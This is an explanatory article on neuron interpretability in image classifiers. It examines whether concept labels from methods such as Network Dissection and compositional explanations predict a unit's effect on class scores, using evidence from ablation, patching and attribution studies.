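# Predicting what a neuron changes in a classifier's output from the concept it responds to

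## Neurons, concept labels and the effect of a neuron on a classification

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a list, such as "bedroom", "kitchen" or "ski slope". The class with the highest score is its answer. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which turn pixels into scores through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on example images sets the numbers, called weights, that these steps use. The steps produce thousands of intermediate values, and researchers call the parts of the network that compute these values neurons, or units.

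Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, often label single neurons with the concepts they respond to. If the images that make a neuron most active all contain beds, the neuron gets the label "bed". Researchers need separate evidence to show that the network relies on this neuron to recognise bedrooms, because that claim is about a later part of the computation. If it is true, switching the neuron off should make the network worse at recognising bedrooms and change little else.

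### What a neuron is

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and its later layers slide more filters over the results. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one per position, with large values where the patch under the filter matches the filter's pattern. The network then applies a non-linearity, usually the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron here is one channel, meaning the whole grid after the non-linearity. An analysis that needs a single number per image can take the mean or the maximum of the grid, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) does.

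A vision transformer works differently. It cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. Attention layers move information between tokens. Between the attention layers sit MLP layers, small two-step networks that process each token by itself, and the neurons are the hidden values in the middle of an MLP, after the non-linearity. Following Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, and leaving out some normalisation terms, one can write the activation of neuron $n$ on a token $z$ as

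$$p_n = \sigma(w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU. The layer then adds the vector $p_n\, w^{\text{out}}_n$ to the token. So one set of weights determines when the neuron is active, and another determines what its activity adds to the computation. Nothing in the architecture forces the two to concern the same thing.

### How a neuron gets its label

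*Network Dissection* (2017) set the pattern for labelling neurons automatically. The method uses Broden, a collection of images with annotations that mark, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. For every neuron $k$ it finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the neuron's grid to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, $M_k$. Then it compares this region with the annotated region $L_c$ of every concept $c$, across the whole dataset:

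$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

The concept with the highest "intersection over union" becomes the label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that a score as low as 0.04 was enough for a unit to count as representing a concept. At that score, 96% of the combined area lies in only one of the two regions. Even the best example units shown scored no higher than 0.3.

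Later methods do not need pixel annotations. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, needs only unlabelled images and a list of words. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to find the word that best matches the images that activate a neuron most. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, adds a similarity threshold because not every neuron has a clear label. Other systems write free-form descriptions. Examples in the survey *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) include MILAN, a small generative network that describes the inputs that activate a neuron most, and MAIA, a language-model agent that can also generate or edit images to test a guess. Most of these methods start from a neuron's highest activations, although Clustered Compositional Explanations, also covered in the survey, splits the activation range into five parts and explains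 each separately.

A label can fit a neuron's most activating images and still be wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that is active on pets and a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In a common check, people judge whether the neuron's most activating images show the concept. "Pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", because every pet is an animal. The reverse check, which measures how many images of the concept activate the neuron, gives "dog" a perfect score. With intersection over union, only "pet" gets a perfect score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested whether 18 such measures detect labels that are too broad or too narrow, and only five passed. These errors matter for prediction because "animal" and "dog" suggest different classes that the neuron might affect.

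Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that one unit may detect more than one concept but keeps only the top-ranked label. Gandelsman and colleagues found neurons that correspond to both ships and cars. The label "ship" alone would give no reason to expect that removing such a neuron disturbs the recognition of cars.

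### The input side and the output side

All these labels describe what makes a neuron active. Oikarinen and colleagues formally treat a label as an approximation of the function from the input $x$ to the activation $a_k(x)$, and they note that most existing explanations are of this type. Concept labels do not measure the function from the activation to the model's output.

Some experiments called "causal" also test only how the input affects a neuron. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method built around a language model, checks its labels by editing images. When it edits the volcano out of a photograph, the activation of a neuron labelled "volcano" falls to near zero. This is good evidence that volcanoes activate the neuron, but it doesn't show how the neuron affects the class scores. Conversely, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) observes that intervening on a neuron's output reveals its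 influence on a decision but cannot establish which concept the neuron encodes.

The clearest measurements of how far a neuron's effect on the output can diverge from the concept it responds to come from language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature (the paper's general term for a neuron or a direction in the model's internal space) that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model produce words about war. The feature's role is to promote expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which becomes clear only when its inputs and its effect on the output are considered together.

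They then tested the descriptions separately on inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model used each description to write sentences that should or should not activate the feature, and the description passed if the first group had the higher mean activation. For MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on the most activating texts passed 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% and 74% for two kinds based on the neuron's effect on the vocabulary. For the output test, a judge model used the description to pick which of three generated texts came from amplifying the feature, so guessing would succeed one time in three. For learned features in Gemma-2 2B, descriptions based on activating texts succeeded 49.2% of the time, against 56.5% and 54.9% for the output-based kinds. The 49.2% rate is well above chance, so descriptions based on activating texts did carry some information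 about a feature's effects, but less than the output-based ones. The size of these differences may not be the same in vision models, though their MLP neurons also have separate input and output weights.

### What there is to predict

The simplest prediction about a neuron's effect is which classes change when the neuron is removed. For a neuron labelled "snow" in a scene classifier, these would presumably include ski slopes and perhaps igloos. A more ambitious prediction also gives the direction of each change. The snow neuron might raise the score of "ski slope" and lower that of "beach", in which case removing it makes ski slopes harder to recognise and beaches easier. The neuron's activation doesn't indicate the direction. After a ReLU it is never negative, but *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that its influence on an output can have either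 sign.

A label also doesn't give the size of a neuron's effect. Distinguishing a neuron that lowers the class's accuracy by one percentage point from one that lowers it by thirty requires some kind of score. Finally, a neuron may affect the classification of some images and not others. It may matter for a ski slope under cloud but not for one in sunshine, where blue sky and lift cables are enough to identify the scene. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* defines a neuron's impact on a single image as the average of its effects on accuracy and on loss, each as a fraction of the model's total, with a positive sign where the neuron helps.

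To measure such effects one needs a quantity to watch. A convenient one is the class margin, the score $s_c$ of one class minus the score of its strongest rival:

$$m(x) = s_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} s_j(x).$$

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) uses this margin with the correct class as $c$. The margin is then positive exactly when the model is right, and it also shows changes too small to alter the predicted class.

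### Ablation, patching and attribution

Ablation overwrites a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the image and lets the later layers recompute. Write $m(x;\, a_k \leftarrow v)$ for the margin after setting neuron $k$ to $v$. Zero-ablation and mean-ablation measure

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = m(x) - m(x;\, a_k \leftarrow 0), \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = m(x) - m(x;\, a_k \leftarrow \bar a_k),$$

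where $\bar a_k$ is the neuron's average activation over a dataset. A positive value means that the neuron was supporting the class. For a convolutional channel the replacement covers every position of the grid.

Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another input, rather than with a constant. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for text, and it can also be applied to images. For example, a researcher can edit the bed out of a photograph of a bedroom, run the model on the edited copy, and save the neuron's activation. The researcher then runs the model on the original photograph, replaces the neuron's activation with the saved value, and checks whether the score for "bedroom" falls. If it does, the neuron's original value was necessary for the score. Patching from the original into the copy tests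 whether that value is sufficient to restore the score. Because the two images differ only in the bed, the result measures the effect of the neuron's response to the bed, not to other things it might respond to.

Running the network again for each of several thousand neurons is slow. An attribution is a score that estimates a component's contribution to one output, and the simplest for a neuron is activation × gradient:

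$$A_k(x) = a_k(x)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_k}(x).$$

The gradient is the rate at which the margin changes for small changes in a neuron's activation, and a single backward pass computes it for all neurons. Multiplying it by the activation extrapolates this rate linearly to zero activation, so the score is a first-order estimate of $\Delta_{\text{zero}}$.

Suppose a neuron enters the margin with weight 2, so that $m = 2a + \text{(everything else)}$, and its average activation over the dataset is 0.5. On an image where its activation is 1.5, zero-ablation lowers the margin by $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ and mean-ablation lowers it by $2 \times (1.5 - 0.5) = 2$. Activation × gradient gives $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. The same arithmetic for two other images gives the remaining rows:

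| Activation on the image | Margin lost under zero-ablation | Margin lost under mean-ablation | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In a linear case like this one, the attribution agrees exactly with zero-ablation. It disagrees with mean-ablation because multiplying by the raw value amounts to comparing with zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) noted for the analogous score on inputs in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. In the last row, the neuron is off, so zero-ablation does nothing, while mean-ablation adds activity and raises the margin by 1. Both the effect of removing the neuron and the list of images on which there is any effect therefore depend on the replacement value.

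### When the simple measures go wrong

Real networks are not linear. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that amounts to the score

$$s = \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2)$$

with both activations at 1. The sum is 2 and the score is capped at 1. Removing either neuron leaves a sum of 1, so the score does not move. The gradient is zero for both, since a small change in a sum of 2 makes no difference to the cap, and activation × gradient is therefore zero as well. Removing both neurons drops the score from 1 to 0. An analyst who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If each neuron averages 0.5 over the dataset, even mean-ablating both would leave the score at 1.

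Patching in the other direction does find them, because setting either activation to 1 on an image where both are zero raises the score from 0 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of arrangement an OR gate, since either component is enough without the other. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, can hide a neuron's role in a similar way.

A gradient can also give a wrong estimate of an input's effect when ablation gives the right one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but the curve is so flat at $x = 1$ that gradient times input is only 0.034. Shrikumar and colleagues show the opposite error with a ReLU that subtracts 10 from its input. An input slightly above 10 produces almost no output, but the slope there is 1, so gradient times input gives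 a contribution of more than 10.

One remedy is to average gradients along a path from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended this idea to hidden neurons under the name conductance. If both activations in the capped example rise together from 0 to 1, the score climbs for the first half of the path and stays flat for the second, so each neuron receives a credit of 0.5. These credits add up to the full score of 1, whereas activation × gradient assigns none of it. But removing either neuron alone leaves the score at 1, so an attribution can divide credit fairly without predicting the effect of an ablation.

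Dhamdhere and colleagues tested several measures of a filter's importance in a GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a measure ranked highest, removed them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the top class's score. The correlation between the measure and this drop was 0.92 for activation × gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. The 0.92 is somewhat inflated because, as they acknowledge, removing filters one at a time is itself a kind of coarse gradient and so favours gradient-based measures. Comparing only top-ranked filters restricts the range of values, but that probably doesn't fully explain the 0.07. Concept labels are based on activation, which on these images was nearly useless for telling which of the strongly active filters mattered to the classification.

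### Ablation as an unnatural state

Ablation is also an imperfect ground truth for judging a prediction, because the network then computes its output from a combination of activations that no natural image may ever produce. Shah and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Ablation is not removal". Zero is an ordinary value for a neuron after a ReLU, but it may not be ordinary in combination with the other activations from a snowy scene.

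Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which ablating a component can damage a model's performance. Deletion removes information that the component carried. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes later layers treat the image as a different one or pushes them into a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that harms performance least. In a small language model on one sentence-completion task, the median component's performance loss under this optimal constant was 11.1% of its loss under zero-ablation and 33.0% of its loss under mean-ablation. Most of the loss measured by the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value. However, they ablated attention heads and whole MLP layers, and replacing a single neuron can mislead later layers much less.

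Patching moves the network less far from its normal range, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, but it does not guarantee a natural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two neurons' activations, over all images of a class, fill a disc of radius $r$. One image lies at the rightmost point, $(r, 0)$ from the centre, and another at the top, $(0, r)$. Copying the first neuron's value from the first image into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The argument extends to almost any shape other than a box aligned with the neurons' axes. Such departures can be harmless, for instance when the next layer's weights cancel them. They can also activate pathways that are normally inactive, and the output may then change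 as the experimenter expected but for the wrong reason.

Interventions are still useful, but a result that holds under only one replacement value deserves less trust. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models that relies mainly on zero-ablation, repeats its main experiments with mean-ablation.

### CLIP and classification without fixed classes

In an ordinary classifier the classes are part of the network, and the last layer holds a set of weights for each. CLIP has no such list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector in a shared space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity of the $N$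 true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The measure of similarity between an image with vector $u$ and a text with vector $t$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, t) = \frac{u \cdot t}{\|u\|\,\|t\|}.$$

CLIP can therefore classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. One puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

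A neuron in CLIP's image encoder affects a classification by moving the image vector. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the image vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the text vector for "dog" is $(1, 0)$ and the text vector for "cat" is $(0, 1)$. The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the answer is "dog". Suppose also that one neuron contributes $(0.5, 0)$ in total to the image vector. Without the neuron, the vector is $(0.3, 0.6)$, the similarities become about 0.45 and 0.89, and the answer changes to "cat". The neuron's effect on the answer depends on both the direction in which it pushes the vector and the class names the user has supplied. If the only alternative to "dog" had been a class with the text vector $(0, -1)$, the answer would have been "dog" with or without the neuron.

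## Object-detecting units in scene classifiers

Researchers first tested the link between a neuron's label and its effect on the output in scene classifiers, convolutional networks that sort photographs into categories such as "bedroom" or "ski resort". Each training photograph is labelled with its scene but not with the objects in it. A unit that responds to beds therefore emerges without any bed labels, presumably because beds help to tell bedrooms from other rooms. The main experiments, from 2017 to 2020, used AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which were standard convolutional networks at the time. Most of these experiments used Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories.

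### From activation map to label

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used an updated version of Network Dissection to label unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. The layer has 512 units, and each produces a 14 × 14 grid of activations per image.

The updated version sets the threshold so that the top 1% of a unit's activations exceed it, instead of 0.5%. It also replaces Broden's human annotations with a separate segmentation network, which marks the area that each of 1,825 concepts occupies. A unit's label is still the concept with the highest intersection over union.

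For unit 150 the winner is "airplane", with a score of 9.0%. That sounds poor, but the threshold itself limits how high a score can go. If $M$ is the unit's area and $L$ the concept's, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(|M|, |L|)}{\max(|M|, |L|)}.$$

The threshold fixes the unit's area at about 1% of all positions. If a concept covers 5% of all positions, even a unit whose area lies entirely inside it scores only 0.2. With the original 0.5% threshold, a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of all positions could not reach the cut-off of 0.04. A low score can therefore result from a bad match or from a concept that covers far more of the images than the threshold allows the unit to cover.

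Unit 150 does better on a test that doesn't depend on area. Bau and colleagues used it to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from all other images by checking whether the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. The balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on airplanes and on other images, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

To check its automatic labels, *Network Dissection* had paid raters look at 15 images per unit of an AlexNet, with the most active regions highlighted, and decide whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covered only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has too few colour and texture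 concepts to describe what those units detect.

The same work includes an experiment that separates good labels from good classification. It replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation $Q$. If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations and $g$ for the rest of the network, the next layer can undo the rotation exactly:

$$g(Q^{\top} Q f(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

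Replacing the units with arbitrary mixtures of them left every class score the same but reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80%. Concepts therefore line up with individual units much more than with arbitrary mixtures, which is a reason to study single units. But two networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in how many of their units have good labels.

### One bed unit in AlexNet

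Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units from an AlexNet one at a time by setting each unit's weights and bias to zero, so that it outputs zero for every image. They then measured accuracy on 200 validation images per scene class. Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer is most active on beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

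Both results can hold because overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes. A fall of 0.2 points in the average corresponds to a net loss of about 73 points summed over all classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. Someone who knew only that the unit responds to beds could have guessed most of this. However, accuracy fell more for "youth hostel" than for "bedroom", which could not be predicted from the label.

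Other units behave similarly. Removing one that responds to waterfalls lowered the classifier's performance on "waterfall" by 50 points and also hurt its performance on "fountain" and "hot spring". In an AlexNet that classifies ImageNet objects, a unit sensitive to trade signs on a white background mattered for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which someone who knew only the unit's label might not have listed together.

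For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-classifying AlexNet, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will always partly reflect chance variation, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement with random mixtures of units, again using a rotation. Removing one random mixture lowered accuracy on its worst-affected class less than removing one real unit did, so chance alone does not explain the class-specific damage.

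They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by an average of about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of the same size made almost no difference. They measured accuracy on the validation images throughout, so they apparently used the same images to choose the units and to measure the drop, which would exaggerate the drop somewhat.

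In this work's most direct test of prediction, Zhou and colleagues predicted which class would lose the most accuracy after a unit was removed. They trained five AlexNets from different random starting points, fitted a logistic regression to the last-layer units of three, and tested it on the units of the other two. The regression's input was a unit's intersection-over-union scores with all 1,198 concepts, which is much more information than a single label. It predicted the right class for 38.67% of the units, while a random guess among 365 classes would be right less than 0.3% of the time. Their table does not include the stricter baseline of always predicting the class that most often lost the most accuracy in the three training networks.

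Two other inputs did almost equally well: a unit's correlation with the predicted probability of each class gave 38.28% accuracy, and its selectivity for each class gave 38.08%. The best and worst of the three inputs differed by only three units out of 512, with 256 units in each of the two test networks. Concept scores thus predicted the most damaged class about as well as a direct record of which classes activate the unit, but all three inputs failed for roughly three units in five.

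Removing a unit also slightly raised accuracy on a few classes. Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between these classes and what the unit detects. The labels helped predict which classes a unit supports, but apparently not which ones it holds back.

### Twenty units for one class

Bau and colleagues used a larger network and a more careful procedure. For each of the 365 scene classes, they zero-ablated each of the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer separately and ranked the units by how much accuracy on that class fell. They ranked the units on training images but used validation images to measure the effect of removing groups of units, so that a unit ranked high by luck would not inflate the result. They measured accuracy as balanced accuracy at distinguishing the class from all others.

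The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The results for this class were as follows:

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

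Twenty units, 4% of the layer, were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The pattern held across the 365 classes. On average, removing the top 20 units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead reduced it by only 3.6 points.

Accuracy over all classes served as the control for general damage. Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered it by 0.7 points, which Bau and colleagues describe as hardly any effect. Summed over 365 classes, however, that is a loss of about 255 points. The ski-resort class can account for at most 100 of these, so other classes must have lost well over 100 points between them. This would be expected if the network also uses its snow, mountain, house and tree units for other scenes. The 20 units are therefore important for ski resorts but not specific to them.

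The experiment also leaves the labels mostly untested. Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage their removal did and looked up the labels afterwards. It is encouraging that the labels of the top four make sense for a ski resort, but to test whether labels predict effects, one would have to select units whose labels fit the class and then remove them.

They did proceed in that order with a different kind of network, a generator that produces images of churches. They selected the 20 units whose activity best matched trees in the generated images. Removing these units reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. Labels can therefore predict effects in a generator, where a unit's activity comes before the object in the image. A classifier's units respond to an object already in the image, and the class scores may or may not depend on that response.

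A second experiment supports the ranking without removing any units. Bau and colleagues altered images by amounts too small to see, so that the network mistook one scene for another. When it classified an altered image of a ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, although the picture contained none of these. Across 1,000 such images, the units whose activity changed most were those ranked most important for the original class or the false one.

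Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched their concepts better than units that were important for one class or none. This is not surprising, since trees and snow appear in many kinds of scene. But it complicates prediction from labels, because the units with the most trustworthy labels tend to affect the most classes.

### Do selective units matter?

Zhou and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who had concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. Their measure compares a unit's average activation on its strongest class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all the others, $\mu_{-\max}$:

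$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

A unit that has a mean activation of 3 on one class and 1 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that is equally active for all classes.

Morcos and colleagues zero-ablated units one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall test loss rose. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this rise was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. The researchers inferred that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a network through the images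 that most strongly activate its units could be misleading.

Averaging over classes explains part of this. Suppose that removing unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and doesn't affect the others, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. In a classifier with 365 equally frequent classes, removing A lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points, and removing B lowers it by 0.5. The unselective unit B therefore looks more than three times as important when only overall accuracy is measured. In their AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but lowered accuracy more on the class that suffered most.

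The averaging argument is weaker for CIFAR-10 because, with only ten classes, removing unit A would lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 5 points. However, almost all of the negative correlation in CIFAR-10 came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The bed unit and the ski-resort units are in the last convolutional layer, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. Morcos and colleagues also state that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as objects, and that their conclusions may not apply to feature selectivity.

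Their choice of zero-ablation could matter too. They used it because replacing several units with their averages damaged the CIFAR-10 network more than replacing them with zero. Li and Janson's figures for a language model suggest the opposite, so neither replacement is reliably less damaging.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that no experiment on single units can settle the matter. Redundancy can hide a unit's importance, as in an OR gate. And ablation can only reveal what happens to a network that learned to work with the unit in place. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit. They therefore changed the training itself, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

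$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\, \mu_{SI}.$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of all units, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ encourages it. A ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, normally reached 51.57% accuracy with an average selectivity of 0.35. With $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was no worse than in the ordinary network. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ the ResNet-18 reached only about 25%.

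A network could reduce the penalty and still be selective by spreading each class-selective signal over several units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. In most layers that maximum fell as the penalty grew, so training had removed selectivity rather than just spreading it across units. But in the last two convolutional layers the maximum barely changed, so class-selective signals probably survived there in combinations of units. These layers are the closest to the ones where Zhou and Bau and their colleagues found class-specific effects.

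The two sides were answering different questions. Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can classify well with units that are far less selective than those it normally learns. A network may still depend on selective units once it has learned them, and the per-class ablations measured that dependence. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in the last convolutional layer, randomly switching off half of its units for each training batch, single units in that layer carried much less class-specific information and fewer of them matched a concept. A unit's concept label may therefore predict the effect of ablating it better in one network than in another, even if both do the same task about equally well.

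Later studies have qualified both positions. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) again found that interpretable units were not critical to a network's overall generalisation, using a measure of a unit's independence within its layer that needs no class labels. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) went furthest, suggesting that class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring". But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data, which might be why networks acquire more of it than they need in the end. It also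 cites follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, and less made them more robust to natural disturbances of the image.

Researchers also label units other than single neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues count any single number computed from the input as a unit. This includes weighted combinations of neurons and the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

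### Labels that combine concepts

A one-word label is often too coarse to predict a unit's effect on the output. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, Network Dissection labels ten of the 512 units "bed" and fifteen "pool table". Units with the same label get the same prediction, even if their effects differ. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single concept with a logical formula built from AND, OR and NOT.

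The method uses beam search because trying every formula would take too long. The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten that best match the unit's active area. It then extends each by one concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. For unit 483, "water" alone has an intersection over union of 0.14, "water OR river" has 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has 0.16.

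Replacing single-concept labels with formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average score over all units from 0.059 to 0.099. Only 42% of the single-concept labels were unique to one unit, while every ten-concept formula was. Some single-concept labels were misleading. For example, Network Dissection labeled unit 106 a "bullring" detector, but the unit's formula includes volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, and excludes football fields.

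Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged 40 to be polysemantic, with formulas such as "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Of the other 88, 50 had formulas made up of related words, and 10 responded to a narrower version of a known concept. The remaining 28 responded to something visually coherent that the dataset has no word for. One of them has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and seems to detect vertical rails. Someone who took that formula literally would expect the unit to help the classifier recognize scenes with buses and might miss its effect on other scenes with railings.

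A unit that closely matches its formula does not necessarily help the network. In the scene classifier, the closeness of the match correlated at 0.31 with the network's accuracy on inputs where the unit is active. The same correlation was −0.60 in a text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, because the easily described neurons there tended to track superficial cues such as the presence of the word "nobody". Both figures are only correlations, and Mu and Andreas did not remove any neurons to obtain them.

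Later work keeps the idea of richer labels but criticises how it was carried out. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the formulas to a unit's lower activations, which also feed into the class scores. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the problem that beam search can miss the best formula. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* replaces logical formulas with weighted sums of concepts.

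### Pasting objects into a scene

Mu and Andreas also made predictions that use a unit's label together with its effect on the output. In ResNet-18 the last convolutional layer connects almost directly to the class scores. The network averages each unit's grid to a single number $\bar a_n$ and computes the score of class $c$ as

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_n w_{c,n}\, \bar a_n.$$

The weight $w_{c,n}$ therefore shows how strongly and in which direction unit $n$ influences class $c$, and the label indicates what to add to the image to activate the unit. For the class "clean room", one of the units with the largest weights has the formula "martial arts gym OR ice OR fountain" and also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor should therefore push the classifier's answer towards "clean room". No person would make that mistake, so if the classifier does, it is fairly good evidence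 that the label and the weight together reveal something about the network.

They built four such images by hand and showed them to the ResNet-18 and to three other networks trained on the same scenes: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. Mu and Andreas obtained these results:

| Original scene | Change to the image | Resulting class | Networks giving that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole | Water coloured blue | Grotto | 3 of 4 |
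| Corridor | Igloo pasted in | Clean room | 1 of 4 |
| Street | Cradle pasted in | Fire escape | 2 of 4 |
| Forest path | Washing machines pasted in | Viaduct | 3 of 4 |

All four changes worked on the ResNet-18, the network whose units and weights were used to choose them. On the other three networks, 5 of 12 attempts gave the same class. Those five results suggest that several networks had learned the same bias from the training photographs, though Mu and Andreas regard the igloo's effect as a quirk of one network. Four hand-made examples don't establish a success rate, because nobody knows how many other combinations of object and class would have failed.

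Unit 483 responds to water that is not blue and supports the class "swimming hole", so its label predicts that blue water will weaken that class, but not which class will win instead. By that standard, the change to the swimming-hole image worked on all four networks, since three answered "grotto" and the fourth answered "hot spring". The prediction depended on the "NOT blue" part of the formula, which had raised the formula's score by only 0.01, so a small gain in fit can matter a good deal for predicting behaviour.

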